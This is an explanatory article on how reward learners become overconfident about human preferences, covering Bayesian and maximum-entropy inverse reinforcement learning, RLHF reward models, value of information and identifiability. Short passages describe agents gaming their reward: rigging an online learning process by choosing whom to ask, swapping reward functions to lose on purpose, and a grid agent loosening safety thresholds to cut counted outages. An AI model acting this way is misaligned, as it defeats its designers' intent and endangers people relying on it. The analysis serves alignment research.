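# Premature collapse of uncertainty about human preferences in reward learning

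## What does it mean for a reward learner to settle on one hypothesis too early?

Reward learning is a set of machine-learning methods that infer what people want from what they choose or do. Designers use it when they cannot write the goal down, since nobody has a formula for a helpful answer or considerate driving. The methods infer a reward function, which is a rule that gives each outcome or response a number representing how much a person values it. A system can then search for the behaviour that scores highest.

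A few choices are rarely enough to determine what a person values. Someone who picks a brief answer over a long one may like brevity, may dislike the long answer's tone, or may have spotted a mistake in it. Each of these is a reward hypothesis, a candidate for the person's actual reward function. A learner can keep a probability distribution over the candidates, or it can pick one and act on it. Premature collapse occurs when the learner concentrates on one hypothesis, or a few similar ones, more than the evidence warrants.

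### How choices become evidence

To learn anything from a choice, a system needs an assumption about how people choose. For comparisons between two items the usual assumption is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

If A has a reward of 2 and B a reward of 1, the person picks A with probability 0.73. A lead of three points raises that to 0.95. Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training language models, that only the difference between the rewards matters. Adding 100 to both rewards in the first example would leave the probability at 0.73.

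Most behaviour involves more than two options, and for that researchers use a more general formula, Boltzmann rationality. The probability that a person picks option c from a set C is

P(c | r, C) = exp(β · r(c)) / Σ exp(β · r(c′)), summed over every option c′ in C.

The rationality coefficient β sets how reliably people pick what they value. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β approaches infinity the probability that they choose the best option approaches 1. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that the Bradley-Terry model is the case with two options and β = 1.

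*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) uses the formula to describe many kinds of feedback as choices among options. In a comparison, the options are the two items shown. In a demonstration, they are all the paths the person could have taken. When someone switches a robot off, the options are switching it off and leaving it running, so the robot can infer that whatever it was about to do had a low reward.

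Jeon and colleagues derive the exponential formula by imagining a person who on average gets within some margin of the best available reward and is otherwise as random as possible. A wider margin means a lower β. This derivation makes the formula reasonable but doesn't prove that people behave this way, and *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that inferring human values accurately will take richer models of bounded rationality. Doubling every reward and halving β also leaves all the choice probabilities unchanged, so choices alone cannot reveal β. According to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), standard methods fix β at one value that represents the overall noisiness of the feedback.

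### From choices to a posterior

Either formula supplies a likelihood, the assumed probability of the observed choices under a given reward hypothesis. Bayes' rule combines it with a prior, the probability of each hypothesis before any data:

P(r | choices) ∝ P(choices | r) × P(r)

Scaling the result so that the probabilities sum to one gives the posterior. A learner can apply the rule one comparison at a time, using each posterior as the prior for the next. Learning is slow because a single comparison carries at most one bit of information, as Zhou and Biyik (2026) note in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*.

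In an invented example, an assistant has three hypotheses about how much more a user values a brief answer than a long one. The user then picks the brief answer once.

| Reward of brief minus long | Prior | Likelihood of picking brief | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | 0.20 | 0.88 | 0.35 |
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| −2 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.05 |

Maximum likelihood ignores the prior and picks the hypothesis that made the observed choice most probable, which is +2, a strong preference for brevity. The maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate is the most probable hypothesis once the prior is included, which is 0, or indifference. The posterior mean reward, an average of the hypotheses weighted by their posterior probabilities, is 0.61, a mild preference for brevity. Each of these point estimates replaces the posterior with a single reward function, and the three differ even though they come from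 the same click. Only the full posterior retains the 5% chance that the user strongly prefers long answers.

Point estimates can also change abruptly. If the user picks the brief answer a second time, the posterior moves to 50% for +2 and 49% for 0. The MAP estimate then switches from indifference (0) to strong liking (+2), even though the two are almost equally probable.

### Two origins

Early researchers in inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the inference of a reward function from observed behaviour, looked for a single function that explained what an expert did. Ramachandran and Amir argued in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007) that a typical problem holds too little information to identify one function, so they inferred a distribution over reward functions instead. In their example, a decision problem with four states, a high reward at any one of three states would explain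 the same behaviour.

They therefore computed a posterior. Their likelihood has the Boltzmann form, with the long-run value of each action in the exponent and a parameter α, equivalent to β, for confidence in the expert's skill. The posterior was too complex to solve analytically, so they sampled from it with a random walk through the space of reward functions. They summarised the samples with the mean, which minimises the expected squared error, rather than the MAP estimate, which poorly represents a posterior with several peaks. They also proved that, for the planning problem they studied, the best policy for the mean reward is the best policy under the whole posterior, so keeping a distribution over rewards does not always change what a system should do.

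A year later, in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) resolved the same ambiguity differently. They represented reward as a weighted sum of features, such as miles of motorway or number of left turns, and noted that many sets of weights make any given behaviour optimal, including weights that are all zero. Among the probability distributions over paths that match the demonstrated feature totals, they chose the one with the greatest entropy, which adds no preference between paths beyond what matching those totals requires.

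The name "maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning" can mislead, because the entropy is that of a distribution over paths, not over rewards. The method finds the reward weights by maximum likelihood and returns one set. Ziebart and colleagues fitted it to more than 100,000 miles of GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh and obtained a single "collective" function for all of them. On withheld trips, the predicted route shared on average 79% of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 72% for a baseline that predicted the fastest route.

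One function did that job well because a learner that matches the drivers' feature totals does as well as they do, whatever their true weights are, provided that reward is a weighted sum of those features. This guarantee covers the roads in the data, but on a different road network, two sets of weights that fitted Pittsburgh equally well could recommend different routes.

Maximum-entropy IRL became the more popular of the two in practice because it scales better to complex environments, according to *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022).

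### The language-model pipeline

Language models took the single-function route as well. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first fine-tune a model on example answers. They then collect human comparisons between pairs of answers and train a reward model, a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number. The training is maximum likelihood under the Bradley-Terry formula. Finally they adjust the language model π to maximise

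E[r(x, y)] − λ · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where x is a prompt, y is the model's answer, and the KL term measures how far the model's distribution of answers has moved from a reference model, usually its own starting point. The coefficient λ sets the price of moving. (Many papers write β for it, which has nothing to do with the β of human rationality.) Recipes have grown since, and Lambert describes 2026 pipelines with many rounds of training, rewards that a program can check, and distillation from specialist models. Learned preferences keep a place in some of them: the published recipe for DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, ends with a stage that mixes checkable rewards with preference reward models.

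The penalty limits the damage a faulty reward model can do, but it does not depend on where the faults are likely to be. A given departure from the reference model receives the same penalty whether raters judged thousands of similar answers or none.

### What the uncertainty is about

A reward model of this kind does output probabilities, but they are easy to misread because the same probability can have different causes. Suppose the model gives a brief answer a 50% chance of beating a long one. The training data may have contained nothing like this pair, one indifferent rater may have seen many such pairs and picked the brief answer half the time, or half the raters may firmly want brevity and the other half firmly want detail.

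Missing evidence produces epistemic uncertainty, which more or better data could reduce. *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a survey of uncertainty in language models, classifies noise in a person's choices as aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from the data themselves. If a person who is indifferent between two options splits 10,000 comparisons evenly, the posterior over the reward gap is very narrow and centered at zero. The learner is right to be certain about the reward gap, even though the person's next choice is still a coin toss.

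Disagreement between people is a separate matter, because there is no single reward function to be uncertain about. A learner that pools ratings from two camps with opposing preferences will grow more and more confident that people are indifferent, even though none of the raters is. Some methods model disagreement separately. For example, *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) models the variance among annotators and lowers the reward where it is high. Even one person's preferences can change, since, as Lambert notes, they drift with experience. Strictly speaking, premature collapse is a failure in handling epistemic uncertainty, in which the learner loses hypotheses about a reward function that the data have not ruled out.

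### Justified convergence and the routes to collapse

A narrow posterior is premature only if the evidence doesn't justify it. Suppose a learner starts with two equally likely hypotheses: the user values brief answers one point more than long ones, or one point less. Under a Boltzmann choice model with β = 1, each pick of the brief answer multiplies the odds that the user prefers brevity by 2.72. One pick raises the probability to 73%, and five in a row raise it to 99.3%. If people do choose as the model assumes, the five picks justify that certainty. A learner that became that certain after one pick would have collapsed too early, even if it was right about the user.

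A standard reward model settles on one hypothesis by design, since it fits a single reward function to the data and never holds a posterior that could narrow. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for measuring reward uncertainty, criticises most existing approaches to reward modelling for producing pointwise estimates that neglect the epistemic uncertainty left by limited feedback. In the extreme case, if maximum likelihood is given one comparison and no limit on the scores, the best fit is an infinite gap between the two answers' scores, because widening the gap always makes the observed choice more probable. In practice developers limit this effect, most commonly by training on the data for only one pass. Policy optimisation then compounds the neglect of uncertainty because it typically treats the reward model's predictions as ground truth, as *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting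 for Mitigating Reward Hacking* observes.

A learner that does keep a posterior can still collapse too early because its likelihood is wrong. In the two-hypothesis example, if people choose with β = 1 but the learner assumes β = 5, a single pick of the brief answer raises the learner's probability that the user prefers brief answers to 99.3%, which should have taken five picks. Of all the users who pick the brief answer once, 27% actually prefer long ones, but the learner puts that share below 1%. The Bayesian arithmetic is correct, and nothing in the posterior reveals the error. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) found that overestimating β is particularly harmful to the inferred reward. When no hypothesis in the set matches the process that produced the data, further data can also make a posterior more certain without making it right.

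Finally, the exact posterior may be suitably broad while the computer's approximation of it is too narrow. Exact inference is infeasible for large networks. Even a bell-shaped posterior over a network's parameters needs a table of covariances that grows with the square of the number of parameters, so a million parameters require a trillion entries. Zhou and Biyik avoid this by tracking the posterior in a small subspace of the parameters. Developers more commonly use a reward model ensemble, in which they train several reward models separately, combine their scores, and treat disagreement among them as uncertainty. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) explains that each member stands for one reward hypothesis, and that a weighted sum over the members replaces an integral over all possible hypotheses.

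An ensemble's uncertainty estimate then depends on which hypotheses its members represent. Five networks trained from the same starting point on the same data may reach nearly the same scores, and their agreement will look like certainty even where a very different reward function would also fit the data. *RewardUQ* evaluates a training method for ensembles of small output layers on one shared language model. The method includes a term that holds each layer near its own random starting values, solely to keep the members diverse. The Laplace approximation, another popular approach, fits a bell curve around the most probable parameters, so it misses any second peak elsewhere in the true posterior. These failures can also occur together, as when an ensemble consists of near-copies that are each fitted with the wrong β.

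## What does a decision lose when one reward hypothesis replaces many?

A distribution over reward functions takes more computing than a single function, and for some decisions it makes no difference. Suppose a plan π leads to outcome o with probability P(o | π). Under a reward hypothesis r, the plan's expected reward is the sum of P(o | π) · r(o) over all outcomes. An agent that is unsure of r averages that sum over its posterior, and it can add up the terms in either order:

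Σ_r P(r) Σ_o P(o | π) r(o) = Σ_o P(o | π) r̄(o), where r̄(o) = Σ_r P(r) r(o)

The function r̄ is the posterior mean reward. Every plan's expected reward under r̄ equals its expected reward averaged over the whole posterior, so the plan that is best on the posterior is also best for the mean. This also holds for long sequences of actions, because how often a plan visits each state depends on the plan and the environment, not on what the person values. Ramachandran and Amir proved their result about the mean for this setting.

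*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) extends the result to a robot that first learns from a person and then works alone. In its example, the robot can make 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. The person values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ. A robot that is certain θ is 0.5 makes 50 of each, because that is worth 50 and 90 of either is worth only 45. A robot that gives even odds to θ = 0 and θ = 1 has the same mean and makes the same choice, although under either hypothesis half of what it makes is worthless to the person.

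Planning with the mean can work well. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) asked people to write a separate reward function for each of several training environments, and treated each function as evidence about the true one. In new environments, plans based on the posterior mean lost on average 69.8% less reward, relative to the best possible plan, than plans based on a single function tuned for all the training environments at once. They acknowledge that planning with the mean ignores uncertainty about the reward, so the gain came from how people supplied the information and how the method combined it.

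The equality fails if the agent can still learn about the reward or is averse to risk. In the forum post *Utility uncertainty vs. expected information gain*, michaelcohen (2023) points out that an agent that expects no future observation to change its beliefs acts on the weighted mixture of its utility functions, however uncertain it is. The equality also doesn't justify using the most probable hypothesis, which can lead to a very different plan from the mean.

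### Three agents with the same evidence

Suppose an agent gives hypothesis H1 a probability of 0.6 and H2 a probability of 0.4. It can take action A, action B or a safe action, or it can give up 1 unit of reward to ask the person which hypothesis is true and then choose.

| Action | Reward under H1 | Reward under H2 | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | −20 | −2 |
| B | −20 | 10 | −8 |
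| Safe | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Ask, then choose | 9 | 9 | 9 |

An agent that adopts the most probable hypothesis, H1, takes A, expecting 10 points but getting −2 on average. An agent that plans with the posterior mean takes the safe action and gets 4. An agent that keeps the full posterior asks first, then takes A or B depending on the answer, and gets 9. Replacing the posterior with H1 therefore loses 11 points, and replacing it with the mean loses 5.

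The agent that plans with the mean can ask the same question, but it treats the mean as the known reward function, so it would take the safe action whatever the answer. Asking would only subtract a penalty of 1, leaving a total of 3. The agent with the posterior can match its action to the answer. Its expected reward before the penalty is the average of the best reward under each hypothesis, which is 10, while the best average reward without asking is 4. The difference of 6 is the value of information, so asking is worthwhile if the penalty is less than 6.

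### A case for the most probable reward

Choi and Kim, in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2011), argue that the most probable reward function is a better point estimate than the mean. The mean averages over many reward functions that contradict the person's behaviour, so its best policy may contradict that behaviour too. Their example is a row of five states with a reward of 0.1 at the left end and 1 at the right end. One action moves right with probability 0.6 and left with probability 0.4, and the other returns to the left end. An expert always tries to move right. An agent that optimises the most probable reward function does the same, but one that optimises the mean chooses to stay when it is at the left end.

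The prior accounts for at least part of this result. Choi and Kim centre it on the true rewards, with a standard deviation of 1, but confine rewards to between 0 and 1. The bell curves are nearly flat over so short a range, so the two ends have almost equal mean rewards before the expert does anything, about 0.47 for the left and 0.54 for the right.

Choi and Kim also compared the methods on grids of up to 1,024 cells, with true rewards drawn from the distribution they used as the prior. On all four problems where they report both, the most probable reward function lost less value than the posterior mean. The losses were closest at 0.41 and 0.50, and furthest apart at 0.16 and 2.21. An exact posterior mean cannot do worse on average if the prior and likelihood are right. The gap must therefore come from errors in sampling the posterior, from a likelihood that treated an optimal expert as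 a noisy one, or from chance, since each figure averages only ten sets of training data. These results are consistent with the theorem, but they are a reason to distrust a poorly computed mean.

### When to stop asking

In the worked example, let p be the agent's credence in H1. Action A has an expected reward of 30p − 20, while asking still yields 9. The agent therefore stops asking and takes A once p exceeds 29/30, or about 0.967.

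An agent with a credence of 0.97 therefore skips the question, which is right if the evidence warrants that credence. But if the evidence warrants only 0.6 and a wrong model of human choice has inflated the figure, the agent takes A and gets −2 on average. It loses the same 11 points as the agent that kept only H1, even though it kept both hypotheses and calculated correctly.

A smaller penalty for asking gives more protection against overconfidence. If a question carries a penalty of c, with c below 6, the agent stops asking once its credence reaches 1 − c/30. This threshold is 0.83 for a penalty of 5 and 0.9997 for a penalty of 0.01, so a moderately overconfident agent will still ask when the penalty is close to zero.

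michaelcohen proposes that expected information gain, rather than uncertainty, is what makes an agent cautious. He measures it as the expected KL divergence between the agent's future beliefs and its present ones. In the worked example the answer carries nearly one bit. But information is valuable only if it could change the decision. If the safe action paid 10, the answer would carry just as many bits and the agent would have no reason to pay for it. michaelcohen adds that the expected gain from an agent's own course of action falls towards zero, so the agent needs a good grasp of the true utility function by the time it stops learning.

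An agent that is still learning has to plan with more than the mean reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues study a game in which a human and a robot share a reward function that only the human knows. They prove that the game has an optimal pair of policies in which the robot's behaviour depends only on the current state and its posterior over the reward, and the human's depends on those and the true reward. *AssistanceZero* (2025) presents such assistance games as an alternative to RLHF for training AI assistants, and the off-switch game applies the same reasoning to whether a robot should let a person overrule it. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026), Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues define the loss from learning while acting as "assistance regret", the gap between the total utility of the interactions and that of the best joint policies in hindsight.

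### Answers that the agent can choose

A question has this value only if the agent cannot steer the answer. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who settles on a career by asking one parent. Becoming a banker gives a reward of 10, and becoming a doctor gives a reward of 1. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", it asks the mother, and so picks its own reward function.

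If asking the mother now subtracts 1 point, the child still asks her, because 9 points as a banker is more than 1 as a doctor. Yet asking the father would have scored one point more under both the banker's reward function and the doctor's. Armstrong and colleagues show that an agent that learns this way may sacrifice value under every reward function it is considering.

A learning process is "unriggable" if the agent's actions cannot change the expected reward function at the end. The agent may still be able to manipulate such a process. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent earns a reward if its side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the two reward functions so that it earns the reward if its side loses. Each reward function still has a probability of one half, but the agent makes the swap because losing on purpose is easier than winning.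 Learning becomes ordinary Bayesian updating only when the reward function depends on facts about the environment that the agent cannot alter, as the worked example assumes.

### Aversion to risk

Suppose now that the agent cannot ask and that its credence in H1 is 0.9. The mean reward of A is 7, so a risk-neutral agent takes A. An agent that maximizes its worst-case reward takes the safe action instead, because A's reward could be −20. It could not make that choice from the mean reward function, which only gives A's reward as 7.

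*Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement* (2025) sorts IRL methods by how they handle the reward functions that fit the demonstrations. Some methods, including maximum-entropy IRL and Choi and Kim's method, pick one of these functions. Others minimise the worst loss over all of them, and a third group, which includes Ramachandran and Amir's method, minimises the expected loss. Planners that guard against bad cases need the spread of the posterior, so they can benefit from it even when no further learning is possible.

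### Putting hypotheses on a common scale

An average over hypotheses assumes that one point of reward means the same thing under each of them. Preferences alone cannot guarantee this. If someone multiplies every reward under H2 by the same positive number, a person whose values match H2 would still make all the same choices, including choices between gambles. The average changes, though, as the worked example shows when the agent cannot ask:

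| H2 rewards multiplied by | Mean of A | Mean of B | Mean of safe action | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.2 | −11.6 | 2.6 | A |
| 1 | −2 | −8 | 4 | Safe |
| 10 | −74 | 28 | 18.4 | B |

The probabilities and the preferences under each hypothesis are the same in every row. Boutilier (2003) identified this sensitivity in decisions based on "expected expected utility", the average over both outcomes and utility functions. The paper used the axioms of decision theory to examine when such decisions are sensible. Adding a constant to every reward under one hypothesis does not change the decision, because it shifts the mean reward of every action equally.

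A Boltzmann model with a fixed β supplies a scale, but it takes that scale from the noise in people's choices, so it treats consistent choices as a sign of strong preference. A person might also choose consistently because the difference is easy to see, even if it hardly matters to them.

Another remedy is to rescale each hypothesis's rewards so that its best outcome scores 1 and its worst scores 0. The result then depends on which outcomes are listed. In the worked example, both hypotheses span 30 points, so the agent still chooses the safe action after rescaling. But suppose the list also includes an outcome that no action can produce, worth −200 under H2 and 0 under H1. The range of H2 grows to 210 points, its rewards get a seventh of their former weight, and the agent switches to A.

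The forum post *Intertheoretic utility comparison* discusses what utility functions should be defined over when an agent is uncertain about its own. It notes that a function over all possible worlds contains far more detail than a choice between two actions needs. Defining utilities over the available actions would remove the impossible outcome from the example, but the scale would then change whenever the set of actions changed.

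An agent that acts on the most probable hypothesis avoids the scaling problem because it doesn't add rewards across hypotheses. Asking the human avoids most of the problem too. Once the agent knows the answer, it acts on one reward function, so it needs a common scale only to decide whether the answer is worth asking for.

### Capable agents with a fixed reward

Committing early loses more reward when an agent is more capable. Suppose a more capable agent multiplies the payoffs of A and B by ten, while the safe action still yields 4 and asking the question still subtracts 1. Acting on H1 then yields −20 on average, acting on the mean yields 4, and asking yields 99.

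*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies the extreme case, in which an agent knows its environment completely and maximises a proxy reward r̂ that approximates the designer's true reward r*. Both functions score only outcomes, and true rewards lie between −1 and 1. For example, a coding agent for an energy grid might have a proxy that counts outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, which makes a catastrophic blackout more likely.

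Two baselines are used to define catastrophe. The contemporary value V₀ is the best expected true reward of any policy that uses no information about the environment or the designer's preferences. For example, an untrained robot that falls over and lies there is useless but harmless. The primordial value V̄ is the best expected true reward that a fully informed agent achieves when it maximises a reward function containing no such information. A superintelligent robot maximising a random function of its camera images might leave the world unrecognisable, so V̄ may be far below V₀. Performance is catastrophic if expected true reward is below a threshold V†, which lies between V̄ + σ̄/2 and V₀, where σ̄ is the standard deviation of the true reward that the misdirected agent obtains.

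The attainability of an outcome is the probability that an agent trying to produce it would succeed, averaged over environments. Let p be the highest attainability of any outcome. The main theorem gives the least information that the proxy must carry about the true reward if the agent is to avoid catastrophe:

I(r*; r̂) ≥ (1/p) · KL(Bern(V†) ‖ Bern(V̄ + σ̄/2))

Bern(x) is a coin that lands heads with probability x. Suppose V† is 0.5, V̄ + σ̄/2 is 0.01 and p is one in a million. The KL term is then about 2.3 bits, so the proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits. Each human comparison provides at most one bit, so this takes at least 2.3 million comparisons.

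The requirement is so large because the designer doesn't know in advance which outcomes will be attainable. If the proxy correctly identifies a thousand good outcomes, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, probably none of them will be. The agent then takes the attainable outcome with the highest proxy score, even if that score is unrelated to how good the outcome is.

The theorem assumes that true rewards are independent across outcomes, so learning about one outcome reveals nothing about another. A second theorem lets groups of outcomes share a reward, and considers whether a group is attainable rather than a single outcome. Marklund and colleagues argue that this helps little because similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together. If outcomes in a large group were instead attainable independently, the agent could nearly always reach one of them. For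 a group that is always within reach, the bound in the numerical example falls from 2.3 million bits to 2.3 bits.

Limiting the agent also helps. Marklund and colleagues prove that even a proxy with very little information can raise performance above V₀ if a strong enough KL penalty keeps the agent close to the best uninformed policies, as long as those policies sometimes differ in value. The same proxy can be catastrophic when a very capable agent optimizes it without such a constraint.

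### Whether updating escapes the theorem

The bound still applies to an agent that keeps a posterior over the designer's feedback. Marklund and colleagues prove in a lemma that an agent does at least as well when the proxy is replaced with the mean of the true reward given that proxy. But this mean contains no more information about the true reward than the proxy did, so the bound applies to it too. An agent that kept the whole posterior would choose the same policy as one that kept only the mean, because it would have nothing left to learn.

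The theorem does not cover an agent that also updates on what it learns about the environment. The theorem assumes that, given the true reward, the proxy is independent of the environment, but this agent's mean reward changes with what it discovers. If the agent's prior correctly describes how preferences and environments are related, its expected true reward cannot fall below V₀, because it can always choose the best uninformed policy and departs from it only when it expects to do better. V† is never higher than V₀, so the agent's performance is not catastrophic by the paper's definition.

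The environment can contain evidence about people's preferences because people have already shaped it. Marklund and colleagues illustrate their theorem with a toy model in which a random policy is more likely to lead to a safe outcome than a random outcome is to be safe. Suppose 1% of outcomes are safe but 90% of policies lead to safe ones. Learning that an ordinary policy leads to a particular outcome is then strong evidence that the outcome is safe. In the energy-grid example, the thresholds engineers chose are evidence that they care about more than the number of outages.

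Marklund and colleagues restrict their theory to rewards that a designer specifies before the agent learns its environment, and leave continual updating as an open problem. The guarantee for the updating agent also depends on the agent's prior being right. If the agent misreads why the engineers set the thresholds where they did, it can become confident in the wrong reward function and loosen the thresholds anyway.

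## Can human behaviour ever single out one reward function?

More data usually corrects a bad prior, but not when two reward hypotheses predict exactly the same behaviour. By Bayes' rule,

P(r₁ | D) / P(r₂ | D) = [P(D | r₁) / P(D | r₂)] × [P(r₁) / P(r₂)]

If two hypotheses give every possible observation the same probability, the likelihood ratio is always 1 and the learner keeps its initial odds. Rewards are then only partially identifiable, meaning that even unlimited data and a correct model of human choice narrow the candidates to a set rather than a single reward function.

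The forum post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares this with physics. Two theories that make identical predictions also keep the same relative probability however much evidence arrives, but a physicist can use either one, because only the predictions matter. Reward functions are different because agents act on them, and two that explain a person's past choices equally well may recommend different actions later.

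### Changes to the reward that leave behaviour alone

Suppose a person receives a reward R(s, a, s′) whenever action a takes them from state s to state s′, and each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. Multiplying every reward by a positive number still doesn't change which plan is best, and neither does adding a constant to every reward if all plans last equally long.

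A less obvious change is potential shaping, which Ng and colleagues introduced in 1999. It assigns an arbitrary number Φ(s) to each state and sets

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Let γ be 0.9, and let Φ be 5 for a park and 0 everywhere else. Entering the park now earns an extra 4.5. Leaving it one step later subtracts 5, which discounting reduces to 4.5, so the two cancel. A walker who likes arriving in the park and dislikes leaving it will take the same routes as one who doesn't care about the park. Shaping changes every plan's total by the same amount, −Φ of the starting state.

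In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) describe another change to the reward function, which they call redistribution. It matters when actions have uncertain outcomes. If a walk is equally likely to lead to sun or rain, raising the reward for sun by 1 and lowering the reward for rain by 1 leaves the walk's expected reward unchanged.

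### What each kind of data leaves open

In 2000, Ng and Russell analysed inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) by assuming that the person always acts optimally. Optimal behaviour reveals little about the person's reward function, since even a reward of zero everywhere fits it. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) recounts that Ng and Russell first described the class of reward functions that fit the observed policy, then picked the one that best separated that policy from the alternatives.

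Noisy behaviour reveals more, because the frequency of a person's mistakes shows how far apart the options are. Cao and colleagues study a person who maximises reward plus a bonus, weighted by λ, for acting randomly. If π(a | s) is the probability of action a in state s, and T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the action leads to s′, the reward functions that fit are exactly those of the form

f(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′), summed over s′

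where v can be any function of the state. With 10 states and 4 actions, there are 40 rewards to find. The action probabilities in each state sum to one, so behaviour supplies only 30 independent numbers and leaves 10 free, one per state. The free numbers are the values of being in each state. A choice reflects both its immediate reward and the value of where it leads, and behaviour in one environment cannot separate the two.

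*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that human comparisons can identify a reward function more precisely than behaviour can. The table combines its results on comparisons with Skalse and Abate's results on behaviour. A trajectory is a full sequence of states and actions, and a fragment is a piece of one.

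| Data, in unlimited supply | What stays open |
|---|---|
| Optimal behaviour | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
| Boltzmann-rational behaviour | Potential shaping and redistribution |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Potential shaping with the same Φ at every starting state, and rewards for unreachable transitions |
| Noisy comparisons of fragments | Only rewards for impossible transitions |
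| Noiseless comparisons of fragments | Positive scaling, rewards for impossible transitions and, in some environments, other changes that preserve order |

Noisy comparisons can narrow down the reward function more than perfectly consistent ones. If a person always picks A over B, we learn only that A has the higher reward. If they pick A 73% of the time, we can infer that its reward is one point higher, but only if their choices follow the Boltzmann formula exactly and we know β (here, 1).

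Raters of language models compare answers to the same prompt, so adding a constant to the reward of every answer to a prompt would also leave their choices unchanged, and the constant can differ for each prompt. This doesn't matter for training, because the model only chooses among answers to the prompt it is given.

### When the ambiguity is harmless

Skalse and Abate prove that two reward functions rank all policies identically in a given environment exactly when some combination of potential shaping, positive scaling and redistribution turns one into the other. With unlimited data on Boltzmann-rational behaviour, a learner can rule out all reward functions except those that differ from the true one only by these transformations. It can then pick any of the remaining functions and lose nothing, provided that it uses the function in the same environment.

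Optimal behaviour gives a weaker guarantee. The reward functions consistent with it all agree on the best policy, but outside trivial environments they can disagree about how the other policies rank. Someone who always commutes by train may rate the bus a close second and hate walking, or the reverse. An agent that finds the best policy will choose the train either way, but if it is trained on the wrong reward function and stops short of the best policy, it might settle on walking for a person who hates it.

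### When the environment changes

Skalse and Abate also prove that the guarantee fails if the probabilities of an action's outcomes change, even for one action in one state. Suppose a person is indifferent between staying in, which is worth 0, and taking a walk that leads to sun or rain with equal probability. The rewards for sun and rain could be 100 and −100, or −100 and 100. In a town where the chance of sun is 51%, the walk is worth 2 under the first hypothesis and −2 under the second, so the best action depends on which is true. Rewards of 10,000 and −10,000 would fit the old behaviour equally well and make the gap a hundred times larger, so a small difference between environments does not ensure a small gap.

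A change in the discount factor has a similar effect. In the park example, an agent that uses the shaped reward with γ = 0.5 still gains 4.5 for entering the park but loses only 2.5 for leaving, so it will go out of its way to visit a park that the person doesn't care about.

Skalse and Abate measure how much two reward functions differ with a distance that is 0 if they rank policies identically and at most 1. In the original environment, the functions that fit Boltzmann-rational behaviour are all at distance 0 from each other. After either change, the largest distance between functions in the same set is 1.

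These theorems describe the worst case over all possible reward functions. A learner whose prior rules out extremely strong preferences about the weather will do better, and Skalse and colleagues note that their version of the result depends on letting rewards vary with the state that follows an action. But any such protection comes from the prior, which cannot be checked against data from the old environment.

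### Two features that always occur together

Suppose raters compare a chatbot's answers, and in the training data every accurate answer cites sources and no inaccurate answer does. Let an answer's reward be w₁ if it is accurate plus w₂ if it cites sources. If raters pick the accurate, cited answer 88% of the time, the Bradley-Terry formula implies that w₁ + w₂ = 2. The comparisons contain no information about w₁ − w₂.

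After deployment, the chatbot has to choose between an accurate answer without citations and an inaccurate one with invented citations. The right choice depends entirely on w₁ − w₂. If the learner starts with independent bell-curve priors for the two weights, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, its posterior for the difference stays the same as its prior, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.41, no matter how many comparisons it is trained on.

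A learner that returns one reward function has to choose a split anyway:

| How the learner chooses | Reward for accuracy | Reward for citations | Preferred answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest sum of squared weights | 1.0 | 1.0 | Neither |
| Gradient descent from (0.3, −0.1) | 1.2 | 0.8 | Accurate |
| Gradient descent from (−0.2, 0.4) | 0.7 | 1.3 | Cited |
| Smallest sum of squared weights, citations counted | 0.02 | 1.98 | Cited |

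Gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount at every step, so the difference between them stays at its random starting value. In the last row, the programmer has recorded the number of citations, ten in every cited answer, instead of a yes or no. The penalty is lowest with a small weight on a large number, so citations get nearly all the credit. If the prior were on the weight per citation, the same coding would also tilt a posterior towards citations, but that posterior would still give a 16% probability that accuracy matters more.

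In the original version of the example, the two answers score equally under the posterior mean, so a random pick does no worse on average. If the learner can ask before choosing, knowing the true difference is worth 0.56 points on average. The posterior shows that the learner should request a comparison between an accurate answer without citations and an inaccurate answer with them.

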